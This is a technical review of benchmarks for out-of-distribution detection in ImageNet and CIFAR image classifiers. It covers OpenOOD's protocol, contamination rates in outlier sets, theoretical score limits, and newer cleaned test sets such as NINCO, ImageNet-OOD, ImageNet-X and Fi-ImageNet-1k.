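On the near-OOD sets, nearest neighbours led the MSP by 11.5 points in v1 but trailed it by 4.9 in v1.5. ImageNet-O probably explains part of this reversal, because its makers chose images that a ResNet-50 with the MSP mistakes for known classes. Zhang and colleagues also fixed bugs between the versions, so the new outlier sets may not account for the whole change. Papers that report OpenOOD results therefore need to give the version.

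### PyTorch-OOD

The closest alternative is PyTorch-OOD, a software library that Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier published in 2022. Zhang and colleagues criticise it for having only 19 methods in May 2023, none newer than 2022, and for including ImageNet-O and the incorrectly resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet among its outlier sets. They also object that its tests reward detectors for flagging drawings and corrupted photographs of known classes.

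The objection to the resized images is well founded, because a simple smoothness test easily detects them. The objection to ImageNet-O is also fair, but it applies equally to OpenOOD v1. The last criticism depends on the definition of OOD, since an operator may want a warning whenever the camera is out of focus. The number of methods matters least to someone who wants to test one new score, and the count is more than three years old.

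### Contaminated sets in the ImageNet benchmarks

Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO because they had found in-distribution objects in earlier outlier sets. Zhang and colleagues adopted NINCO but also kept Textures and added SSB-hard, and audits have found both of those sets contaminated. Under equal weighting, SSB-hard accounts for half of the near-OOD average and Textures for a third of the far-OOD average.

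Zhang and colleagues included SSB-hard because they wanted each near-OOD group to have a set from the same source as the ID data, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising a different style of photograph. SSB-hard and ImageNet-1K both come from ImageNet-21K. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, points out that NINCO has only 64 classes. NINCO alone would therefore be a small basis for the near-OOD score. An author can reduce the problem by reporting SSB-hard and NINCO separately, which the evaluator's results allow.

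The ID data also has errors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports 655 OOD images in the ImageNet-1K validation set, from which OpenOOD takes its ID test images. Even if all 655 were among the 45,000 ID test images, they would make up less than 1.5% of the total, so removing them could change an AUROC by at most about 1.5 points.

### Near and far according to earlier detectors

Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR outlier sets by content but the ImageNet ones by detector performance. They then cite the large gap between the two ImageNet groups' AUROCs as evidence that the groups differ in difficulty. This reasoning is circular for the detectors they used to sort the sets, and the difference may not hold for a detector that works differently. For example, RankFeat, a post-hoc method that modifies the network's feature matrices, had an AUROC of 56.9% on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200 and only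 38.2% on the far-OOD sets.

The grouping by content is independent of the detectors, but it does not always predict difficulty. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the MSP scored 80.3% on the near-OOD sets and 77.8% on the far-OOD sets, which are supposed to be easier. The energy score and the maximum logit also did slightly worse on the far-OOD sets.

Researchers can easily read too much into ImageNet's near-OOD and far-OOD labels. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) propose FOLD, a score that measures how sharply a function of the network's outputs curves. On ImageNet-1K, one of their curvature measures averaged 702 for ID images, 1,171 for near-OOD images and 1,972 for far-OOD images. They conclude that curvature grows with the severity of the distribution shift, but they also note that the ImageNet groups reflect detection difficulty.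 The rise from near-OOD to far-OOD on ImageNet therefore shows that curvature is higher for the outliers that earlier detectors found easier. Their CIFAR results are better evidence for the conclusion because the CIFAR groups do not depend on detectors.

### Validation outliers from the test datasets

OpenOOD's validation outliers for ImageNet are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is a far-OOD test set. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the validation outliers come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also a near-OOD test set. Even when the validation and test images show different classes, they can share a source, a style and a method of selection. A setting that suits the validation images may therefore suit the corresponding test set better than it suits outliers in general.

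*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines this problem in detectors that learn a weight for each network layer from ID images and outliers. The usual check holds back some images from each outlier set, which stops the detector from memorising those images but still lets it learn what the set as a whole looks like. Excluding the whole outlier set from fitting showed that most of the reported gain came from familiarity with the set.

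OpenOOD's automatic search should be less affected by this leak, because it only picks from a short list of settings. But the protocol does not limit how much an author may fit to the validation outliers. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) detects an outlier by checking whether the classifier orders its classes in an unusual way, with a weight for each position in the order learned by regression on the validation images. Its headline result is for ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard and NINCO, neither of which supplies validation outliers, so the leak does not explain that result. The leak is more likely to have affected its figures for OpenImage-O, and for Tiny ImageNet in the CIFAR tests.

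One remedy is to report the average without the set that supplied the validation outliers. Another is to tune without real outliers, as Park and colleagues do in a variant of FOLD that creates artificial outliers by masking some of the logits of ID images.

### A public test and a public leaderboard

OpenOOD's test images are public, and an author can run the evaluator as often as they like. Someone who tries twenty variants of a score and submits the one with the best test results has selected on the test set, even if every variant followed the rules for hyperparameters. The submission would look the same as one from a single attempt. A competition with hidden test images and a limited number of entries would make this harder, but someone would have to run every submitted detector.

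How much this has inflated OpenOOD results is unknown. Lu and Yan's five-point effect for graph detectors came from choosing among checkpoints, and a post-hoc score on a fixed network involves no such choice. But even a small effect matters when the claimed improvements are small, such as the average AUROC gain of 1.63% that Park and colleagues report for FOLD.

The protocol also does not fix how long networks are trained. Denipitiyage and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 500 epochs and their ImageNet-200 networks for 300, compared with 100 for OpenOOD's classifiers. If the methods they compared against were trained for only 100 epochs, longer training may explain part of the gain.

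Shared code can also spread mistakes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) builds its experiments on another group's modified copy of OpenOOD. It prefers that copy's version of Gram, a score that uses correlations between features in several layers, because it follows the official implementation. OpenOOD's figures for Gram are poor, with a near-OOD AUROC of 58.7% on CIFAR-10, and a reader cannot tell from the leaderboard how much of that is due to the method rather than the implementation.

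### OpenOOD in 2026

According to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's GitHub page from June 2026, v1.5 is still the latest release. The latest news item is from November 2024, but the list of methods has grown to more than 60. Zhang and colleagues had planned a second version that would include object detection and text. The source of the project page still contains a call for volunteers to build v2.0, but the maintainers have hidden it from view. The leaderboard page, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has only one news item, the June 2023 launch, but this is weak evidence of inactivity because new entries need not be announced as news.

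OpenOOD does not require registration, so the number of papers that follow its protocol is uncertain. Scopus, a citation database, listed 150 citations of the 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues in early 2026, but a paper can cite it without using the benchmark. Park and colleagues and Denipitiyage and colleagues both follow OpenOOD's choice of datasets. However, Denipitiyage and colleagues call ImageNet-200 "TinyImageNet", which is the name of a different 200-class dataset and of an outlier set in their own CIFAR tests. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, presents OpenOOD's splits as standard and credits the 2022 paper, but its list for CIFAR includes SVHN, which the 2022 paper did not use there. An older protocol with four far-OOD sets and no near-OOD sets is also still used for comparison. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) includes it alongside OpenOOD v1.5 in a study of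 zero-shot detectors, which recognise classes from their names without training on ID images.

*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) proposes replacing the fixed split with a dual form of cross-validation for OOD detection. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into parts, tests on each part in turn while training on the others, and averages the results. Rotating the data would make a result less dependent on one lucky split. It would address the weakness in OpenOOD's validation outliers only if whole datasets were rotated, because rotating images within OpenImage-O would leave images from the same source in both the validation and test sets. Rotating the ID training data would also require training a new classifier for each part. That is feasible on CIFAR but takes a lot of compute on ImageNet-1K, where even Zhang and colleagues relied on a single ready-made network.

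## How many images in popular ImageNet outlier sets show ImageNet classes?

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked twelve outlier sets used with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. They drew 400 random images from each set and searched each image for objects from any of the 1,000 classes. They left out images that were too unclear to judge, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. The table gives the share of the remaining images that showed an ID object.

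| Outlier set | Source of the images | Share with an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 scene categories from Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species from iNaturalist, a site for wildlife observations | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | classes in ImageNet's 2010 competition but not its 2012 one | 26.9% |
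| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that a ResNet-50 confidently put in known classes | 20.2% |
| Textures without four categories | the other 43 kinds of pattern | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images, sorted by human labellers | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the order of the first three sets is uncertain. The 2.5% for iNaturalist is only about ten images. The gap between the two cleanest sets and the others is much larger than the margins of error.

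### Contaminated classes and contaminated images

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways in which ID objects get into an outlier set. In categorical contamination, a class in the outlier set overlaps with an ID class. Places has a hayfield category, for example, and hay is an ImageNet-1K class. Its cornfields show corn, its lagoons count as seashore or lakeshore, and its underwater scenes mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers. Huang and Li selected the 50 Places categories in 2021 and described them as absent from ImageNet-1K. Species was likewise built from species that were not in ImageNet-21K, but its largest group is fungi, and mushroom is an ImageNet-1K class.

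In incidental contamination, an image's labeled class is not in ImageNet, but the image also shows an object from a class that is. A picture of the sky may include a plane, and a picture of a table knife may include a plate. Comparing lists of class names does not reveal these cases.

Textures has both problems. The paper that introduced ViM removed four of its categories because they matched ID classes: bubbly (bubble), honeycombed (honeycomb), cobwebbed (spider web) and spiralled (spiral). This lowered the contamination only from 25.6% to 20.0%, and the remaining categories include "striped", which contains many photographs of zebras. If the 47 categories are equally large, the four removed make up 8.5% of the original set and the contaminated images in the other 43 make up about 18%, so the removal eliminated less than a third of the contamination.

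### Why ImageNet-21K's hierarchy lets known classes in

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a tree from general to specific. No ImageNet-1K class lies above another in this tree. ImageNet-21K has no such restriction, so an ImageNet-21K class outside ImageNet-1K can lie directly above or below an ImageNet-1K class.

Researchers often build outlier sets from ImageNet-21K classes that are not on the ImageNet-1K list. Some of these classes are subtypes of ID classes, such as rainbow lorikeet (a lorikeet) and bobwhite quail (a quail). Others are broader classes that include an ID class. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of frozen dessert, which includes ice cream.

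Excluding every class above or below an ID class in the WordNet tree would help, but the tree omits many relationships. WordNet does not place police dog above or below any other dog class, yet most police dog images show German shepherds. It also doesn't connect herbivore to cattle, though the herbivore images include cattle. Distance in the tree seems to give little protection. The two SSB sets divide ImageNet-21K classes by their distance from ImageNet-1K classes, and SSB-easy, which has the more distant classes, is more contaminated than SSB-hard.

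The way individual images are selected can increase contamination. ImageNet-O kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to known classes. This filter probably favoured contaminated images, because a network should be confident when an image really does show a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a clean and difficult set requires manual inspection, since an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem the set is meant to pose.

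### How a better classifier can get a worse result

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the effect on evaluation with two networks, a ResNet-50 and a stronger Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With MSP as the score, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images was 38% for both networks.

One outlier image shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The ViT identified the pole, which is an ImageNet-1K class, with confidence above the threshold, so the test counted a false positive. The ResNet-50 had low confidence in every class, so the test counted the image as a correctly detected outlier. Another image shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ID class, with oranges in the background. The ViT identified the oranges, and the test again counted an error. The ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was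 so low that the test counted this as a correct detection.

To measure the effect on whole sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated FPR@95 before and after removing the contaminated and unclear images. These are the results for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K:

| Outlier set | Score | All sampled images | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Places | Mahalanobis distance | 58.3% | 32.0% |
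| Species | MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Species | Mahalanobis distance | 49.5% | 16.3% |

Many of the apparent errors were on images that a detector should have accepted. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the false positives on Species contained ID objects. On OpenImage-O, where few images contained ID objects, removing them changed the MSP's FPR@95 by less than a percentage point.

Contamination also hid differences between scores. The Mahalanobis distance was only 1.2 points better than the MSP on the full Places sample, but 7.9 points better on the clean images. The relative Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than the MSP on the full sample (60.2% against 59.5%) and slightly better on the clean one (37.9% against 39.9%). This reversal is weak evidence, because the clean sample has only about 150 images and two points correspond to three of them. The changes for the Mahalanobis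 distance are too large to explain by the small sample size.

### What result would a perfect detector get?

Bitterwolf and colleagues note that even a perfect detector would have an FPR@95 well above zero on the contaminated sets, but they do not calculate by how much. The estimate here uses their rates but is not part of their audit. It assumes that a share p of the outliers contains ID objects, that these images score exactly like ordinary ID images, and that the detector gives every true outlier a lower score than any ID image.

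The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then also accepts 95% of the contaminated images, and none of the others:

FPR@95 = 0.95 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = 0.95p

For the AUROC, compare a random ID image with a random outlier. If the outlier is a true one, the ID image always scores higher. If it is contaminated, the comparison is a coin toss:

AUROC = 1 · (1 − p) + ½ · p = 1 − p/2

| Outlier set | Contamination p | Lowest FPR@95 | Highest AUROC |
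|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 71.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8% |

Published results are better than these limits. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, propose a post-hoc method that multiplies an existing score by a factor computed from the activations just before the network averages them into its feature vector. They test it on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures and average the results. The audit did not cover SUN. Even if SUN were completely clean, the limits for the other three would hold the average AUROC of a perfect detector to about 89% and its average FPR@95 to no less than 20.8%. Any contamination in SUN would make both limits stricter. These are the averages that Hassan and colleagues report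 for a ResNet-50:

| Detector | Average FPR@95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.8% | 82.8% |
| Energy score | 57.5% | 87.1% |
| ReAct | 30.8% | 93.3% |
| ASH | 22.8% | 95.1% |
| Catalyst with ReAct | 17.0% | 96.2% |

ReAct and ASH exceed the AUROC limit, and Catalyst with ReAct exceeds both limits. To reach its average, Catalyst with ReAct would need an AUROC of at least 84.7% on Places even if it scored perfectly on the other three sets. That is well above the limit of about 70% for Places.

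This comparison is valid only if both papers refer to the same Places images, which is very likely. Hassan and colleagues say their Places set was selected to avoid overlap with ImageNet, and they cite ReAct for the choice of sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues audited a 50-category selection from Places and list the ReAct paper among those that use it.

A perfect detector, as defined here, cannot beat the limits, so the assumption about contaminated images must be wrong for these detectors. They give many images with ID objects lower scores than ordinary ID images. On Places, where 59.5% of images are contaminated, an AUROC of 84.7% means that a random ID test image outscores a random contaminated image at least 74% of the time, even if the detector separates all the true outliers perfectly, compared with 50% if it scored both kinds of image alike.

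The audit's figures support the same conclusion. Comparing the Places results before and after cleaning shows that the ViT accepted roughly three quarters of the removed images with the MSP or the Mahalanobis distance and a little over 60% with ViM, against 95% of ordinary ID images. As a result, ViM's FPR@95 on the full Places sample was 48.4%, also below the supposed minimum of 56.5%.

A likely reason is that ID objects in outlier sets are often small, partly hidden or in the background, whereas the labelled object in an ImageNet test photograph is usually the main subject. A detector may also react to the type of scene or the style of the photograph. The limits therefore apply only to a detector that recognises ID objects equally well in outlier sets and in ImageNet test photographs. If future networks get closer to doing so, their results on Places should get worse, and readers of the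 results table would mistake this improvement for a decline.

By the same estimate, the highest average AUROC in OpenOOD would be 89.6% on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K (SSB-hard and the hand-checked NINCO) and about 95.4% on the far-OOD sets. The far-OOD figure assumes that OpenOOD's copies are as contaminated as the audited samples and that its copy of Textures lacks the four overlapping categories. ReAct's far-OOD average in OpenOOD v1.5 was 93.7%, so further gains there could come largely from rejecting images that show known classes.

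### Does a known object in the background count?

Whether incidental contamination is an error depends on the definition of OOD. Under Bitterwolf and colleagues' strict definition, it is. When they build a clean set, they also exclude images they cannot judge, and they interpret class names broadly. For example, one ImageNet-1K class has the keywords orangutan, orang, orangutang and *Pongo pygmaeus*. *Pongo pygmaeus* refers only to the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan still fits the keyword "orangutan", so they would not use it as an outlier. They do allow the northern elephant seal, which, unlike the ID class sea lion, has no visible ears. In their audit, they counted borderline cases like the Sumatran orangutan as unclear, so these cases did not inflate the rates.

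In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues describe two other definitions. Under the traditional one, new-class detection, an image's label in the source dataset determines whether it is OOD, so an image labelled sky is OOD even if it contains a plane. Under the more recent one, failure detection, an image is ID if the classifier labels it correctly and OOD if it does not, so its status can vary between networks. The picture of the flying fox would arguably be ID for the ViT, which correctly recognised the oranges, and OOD for the ResNet-50, which classified it as a squirrel monkey.

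Relying on source labels would excuse only some of the contamination. An image labeled "hayfield" shows the ImageNet class "hay" under any sensible reading of the two labels. Textures labels name patterns, but a zebra in a photograph labeled "striped" is often the main subject. The audit reports one rate per set, which combines these cases with background objects, so it does not show how much contamination would remain if background objects were allowed.

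For an image like the flying fox with oranges, the right decision depends on what the detector is for. Someone deciding whether to trust the answer "orange" would want the detector to accept the image, while someone looking for unfamiliar animals would want it flagged. The best argument for the strict rule is that it keeps such images out of the test, so neither decision counts as a mistake. But the test then no longer covers new objects that appear next to familiar ones, which a detector in a self-driving car would encounter all the time.

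Even the strict rule leaves some cases unresolved. Yang and colleagues point out that violas and violins look almost identical in photographs unless they are side by side, and that many images of the ImageNet-21K class basin could equally belong to the ID class lakeside. A detector has no visible evidence for rejecting such images, even though their class names may make them OOD.

### Contaminated sets in papers from 2025 and 2026

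The audit found that more than half of the images in Places show ImageNet classes. In a 2026 paper published about three years after the audit, Hassan and colleagues still use Places and the full version of Textures, and they describe their four ImageNet outlier sets as "carefully curated to avoid class overlap" with ImageNet.

Hassan and colleagues decided against using OpenOOD, partly because it excludes SUN, Places and four "complex categories" of Textures, which they regard as difficult tests. The four categories are bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled, which the ViM paper had removed because they match ImageNet classes. Some of the difficulty is therefore due to wrong labels. A detector that correctly accepts a photograph of a honeycomb scores worse than one that rejects it. Their other objection, that OpenOOD tunes detectors on real outliers, is fair and does not depend on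 the choice of test sets.

The contamination also makes Catalyst's improvement hard to interpret. Adding it to ReAct raised the average AUROC from 93.3% to 96.2%, but the average does not show how much of the gain came from detecting more true outliers and how much from rejecting more images with ID objects. Separate results on clean images would show this. Bitterwolf and colleagues released the 2,715 OOD images left after they cleaned their samples, and they recommend reporting results on these alongside the original sets.

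Papers that follow OpenOOD, such as those on RankOOD (2025) and FOLD (2026), use SSB-hard and Textures but not Places. Even without the four overlapping categories that OpenOOD leaves out, Textures would still have about 20% contamination. The rates, including the 41.6% for SSB-hard, are too high for RankOOD's main result, which uses ImageNet-200 as ID, because images of the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes are true outliers for that classifier. The full rate applies to FOLD's results on ImageNet-1K.

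## How good are the cleaned test sets that followed?

Researchers have since built three outlier sets that are meant to contain no ImageNet-1K objects: NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-X, another recent set, has a different purpose. Recent methods scored almost alike on the older sets, so ImageNet-X was designed as a harder test for vision-language models, which match images to text.

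| Test set | OOD images | OOD classes | Source of the OOD images | Manual checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (2023) | 5,879 | 64 | mostly wildlife photographs, plus food, indoor objects and scenes | every image |
| ImageNet-OOD (2023) | 31,807 | 637 | ImageNet-21K | samples from each class, and 1,000 images individually |
| ImageNet-X (2025) | 25,000 | 500 | ImageNet-1K validation set | none described |
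| Fi-ImageNet-1k (2026) | 655 | 522 | ImageNet-1K validation set | every image, by two or three people |

### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues started from named classes in existing or newly collected datasets. Of the 64 classes they used, 35 came from Species, seven from Food-101 and the rest from six other kinds of source, including Flickr. They looked for varied and difficult classes, and used WordNet definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia to rule out any that overlapped with ImageNet-1K.

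They then inspected every image themselves. To help them remember the 1,000 ID classes, they displayed the five that a ViT ranked most likely for each image. They removed an image if an ID object was even partly visible, if they could not decide, or if the named object was missing, as in photographs of animal traces. Displaying only five classes probably made them more likely to overlook ID objects whose classes were not among the five.

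Difficulty varies widely between the classes. A ViT with the Mahalanobis distance accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with the ID class sea lion, and 84% of donuts, which they confuse with bagels. The fur seals can be recognised, since a ViT trained on the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of them correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend averaging FPR@95 over the 64 classes and publishing the result for each class, so that readers can see such failures.

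Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, argue that sets like NINCO, whose images come mostly from outside ImageNet, may have hidden covariate shift. Results in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* are consistent with this. For all eight supervised networks in its main comparison, the best FPR@95 was lower on NINCO than on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same source as the ID data. This is weak evidence, because the two sets also contain different classes. A better test would compare photographs of the same new classes from both sources.

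### ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues kept the source constant by taking all their images from ImageNet-21K, and narrowed down its classes in five steps:

1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes, every class above or below one of them in the WordNet tree, and the classes that WordNet files under "organism". This left 5,074 classes.
2. Comparing each of these with all 1,000 ID classes would have taken more than five million comparisons. They therefore considered only classes that share a direct parent with an ID class, as ovens do with microwaves. This left 2,874 classes and 13,831 pairs to compare.
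3. They looked at example images for these pairs and picked 1,000 classes that they could tell apart from the ID classes.
4. They removed classes that a network might treat as variants of a broader known category. If a network knows only dogs and vehicles, for example, it may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat should count as OOD.
5. They examined the 1,000 images that a ResNet-50 placed closest to ImageNet-1K validation images and removed ambiguous images and classes. One of these classes was aqualung, because nearly all its images show a scuba diver, which is an ID class.

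Selecting the classes for ImageNet-OOD took 20 hours, and the final review took six. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* says that people inspected every image in the set, but Yang and colleagues describe checking only 1,000 images individually. Some incidental contamination is therefore likely. For example, the published class list includes ski binding, pestle and volleyball net, and images of these could also show skis, mortars and volleyballs, which are ImageNet-1K classes.

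Removing organisms from ImageNet-OOD avoided many doubtful labels but left a large part of the problem untested. The published list has no animals, although it still includes some people (astronaut, nurse) and plants (kohlrabi). ImageNet-1K has 59 classes of birds alone, and some of the hardest NINCO classes are animals that resemble known ones. A detector could do well on ImageNet-OOD and still accept most unfamiliar species. Yang and colleagues' finding that newer scores barely improve on the MSP therefore applies mainly to man-made objects and food.

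Taking ImageNet-OOD's images from ImageNet-21K also creates a problem when testing pretrained networks. Five of the eight networks in the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* comparison were trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K, so their training data probably included many ImageNet-OOD images with their correct labels. Kirchheim and colleagues warned about this leak through pretraining.

### ImageNet-X

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) split ImageNet-1K itself into ID and OOD classes in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They grouped its 1,000 classes under their 558 direct parents in WordNet and divided each group between ID and OOD. For example, Dalmatian became an ID class and Great Pyrenees became an OOD class. Each side has 500 classes and 25,000 validation images. A zero-shot detector needs only the names of the 500 ID classes, whereas an ordinary classifier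 would need retraining without the 500 OOD classes.

The split does not give every OOD class a close ID relative. The 1,000 classes fall into 558 groups, so at least 116 groups must contain a single class with no sibling.

Noda and colleagues tested nine methods based on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. The methods' AUROCs ranged only from 90.4% to 94.8% on iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O combined, but from 67.4% to 81.0% on ImageNet-X, which makes the methods easier to distinguish. The range was already 60.4% to 82.5% on two older sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, combined, so only the easier older sets were saturated. The stronger argument for ImageNet-X is that its ID and OOD images share a source.

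### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images in the ImageNet-1K validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Seven trained annotators could mark an object as "not sure", or mark an image as containing none of the ImageNet classes. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a team from the same Prague research group reviewed the 2,597 images that this relabelling left without a class.

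Two annotators judged each image independently. They had five kinds of evidence:

- a description by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4;
- the results of a reverse image search;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the ID classes that a vision-language model considered closest;
- the ID classes to which Volkov and colleagues' annotators had often moved images with the same original label.

An image counted as OOD only if the annotators could give its main object a specific name outside ImageNet-1K and saw no ID object anywhere in it. For example, one fish originally labeled "electric ray" turned out to be a Denison barb. If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

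| Verdict in the reannotation | Images | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the ImageNet classes | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Not sure | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

In the first row, the second team found ImageNet-1K objects in 42% of the 474 images that trained annotators had declared free of them. These images were unusually difficult, so the rate doesn't carry over to NINCO, but it gives reason to doubt that a single inspection can make any set completely clean.

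The 655 OOD images cover 522 classes, and 58% of them show animals. The annotators marked 358 as close relatives of the original class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. Others are much less related to their label, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool. Because each object needed a specific name, the set excludes objects that nobody could identify, which a detector in use would also need to flag.

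### Errors among the ID images

ImageNet tests normally take their ID images from the validation set, so these 655 images counted as ID. A detector that flagged the Denison barb image as OOD would have scored lower for a correct decision.

Researchers have known for years that ImageNet's validation labels contain errors. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels and found that recent classifiers had improved much less on them than on the originals. Estimates of the error rate differ widely. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) includes an estimate of about 20% in its overview of earlier corrections, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* cites one of about 6%, and Volkov and colleagues put it at about 12%.

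Most of these errors do not affect OOD detection. Volkov and colleagues' counts add up to 6,036 wrong labels, but 4,150 of those images show another ImageNet-1K class and so are still ID. Only 1,886 images, or 3.8% of the validation set, have no valid class. The count in the later review is higher, at 2,597, probably because it includes many uncertain cases and the annotators were still revising their work.

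The effect on FPR@95 is also small for current detectors. With 50,000 ID images, the threshold rejects the 2,500 with the lowest scores. If 35% of the 655 OOD images, about 230, are among them, the detector rejects about 2,270 of the 49,345 other images and so accepts 95.4% of them instead of 95%. If it ranked all 655 OOD images lowest, it would accept 96.3%, so the distortion would grow as detectors improved.

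ImageNet-X is more exposed to label problems because both its ID and OOD images come from the validation set. Volkov and colleagues report that a third of validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet-1K class, so a picture from an OOD class may also contain an ID object. They also list near-synonyms among the classes, such as laptop and notebook computer. If a split puts one of these in the ID half and the other in the OOD half, a detector has no sensible way to separate them.

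### Why are there two lowest error rates for Fi-ImageNet-1k?

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* compares outlier sets using EVA02-L, the most accurate of its eight supervised networks. For each set, it reports the lowest FPR@95 among 21 post-hoc scores. The table also gives the corresponding figures for a ResNet-50, and includes the 2,715 images that remained after Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned eleven older sets.

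| Outlier set | EVA02-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned images from older sets | 12.2% | 51.6% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 64.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 80.2% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k is by far the hardest set for EVA02-L, whose error rate on it is 3.8 times its error rate on NINCO. For the ResNet-50 the ratio is only about 1.4, so the 3.8 figure is specific to one strong network.

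The abstract gives 51% as the lowest FPR@95 of any combination tested, but the lowest rate in the table of supervised networks is 64.4%. Both figures are correct, because the 51% comes from a model outside that table. That model is SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model that was not trained on ImageNet-1K and used a list of names for things outside the ID classes. The 64.4% comes from DINOv3-7B, a large network with only its last layer trained on ImageNet-1K labels. It used a variant of the relative Mahalanobis distance that first scales every feature vector to length one.

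That detector uses a score called NegLabel. It measures the similarity a(x, t) between an image x and a name t, and calculates the share of the total similarity that falls on ID names:

s(x) = Σ a(x, ID names) / [Σ a(x, ID names) + Σ a(x, negative names)]

A photograph of a tayra should score low if "tayra" is among the negative names. GPT-5.4 supplied about 20 similar-looking categories for each ID class, roughly 19,600 names in total. Without negative names, the best scoring method for SigLIP2-g had an FPR@95 of 71.8%. With the GPT-5.4 names, the model's FPR@95 was 51.3%, and adding 5,000 WordNet terms lowered it to 51.2%.

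The 51% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters chose the number of negative names partly based on results on Fi-ImageNet-1k itself. GPT-5.4 had also helped the annotators identify the images, so objects it could name may have been more likely to enter the test set, which would favour a detector that relies on its vocabulary. Neither effect is likely to account for a gap of 20 points. When the experimenters supplied the 522 correct names as negatives, FPR@95 fell to 6.0%, so the model could distinguish most of the images once it had the right words, though in practice nobody would have those words in advance.

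### Images selected for being hard

A difficult test can mislead if the way its images were chosen disadvantages one detector. ImageNet-O is the clearest case, because its makers selected images that fooled a ResNet-50. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers with the MSP, and the ResNet-50 did worst on ImageNet-O. The bias also appears with other scores. Ranked by the best FPR@95 reported in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ImageNet-O is the second hardest of 14 older sets for a ResNet-50 but the eighth hardest for EVA02-L.

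Galil and colleagues' solution was to build a separate test for each detector. They took 200 images from each suitable ImageNet-21K class and used 150 of them to calculate the detector's average confidence:

difficulty of a class = average confidence on its 150 images

They sorted the classes by this number and took 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest to the hardest. The other 50 images from each class formed the test. Keeping the test images separate from the images used for sorting improves on ImageNet-O, where the images that fooled the network were also the test images.

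This is useful for finding one detector's strengths and weaknesses, but it makes two detectors harder to compare. Each detector's hardest level contains the classes that it finds most confusing, and these may differ between detectors, so a higher AUROC there does not show which detector would do better on the same images. As in ImageNet-O, selecting for high confidence may also increase contamination at the hardest levels. Galil and colleagues removed overlapping classes from their collection but did not check every image, and an audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues found many ID objects in it.

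Some of the hard classes are genuine outliers. Every model that Galil and colleagues studied classified more than half of the viceroy butterfly photographs as monarchs, a different species that is an ID class. The visible difference is a black line across the viceroy's hindwing. Galil and colleagues keep such classes by default but let users remove them, since an application may not need the distinction.

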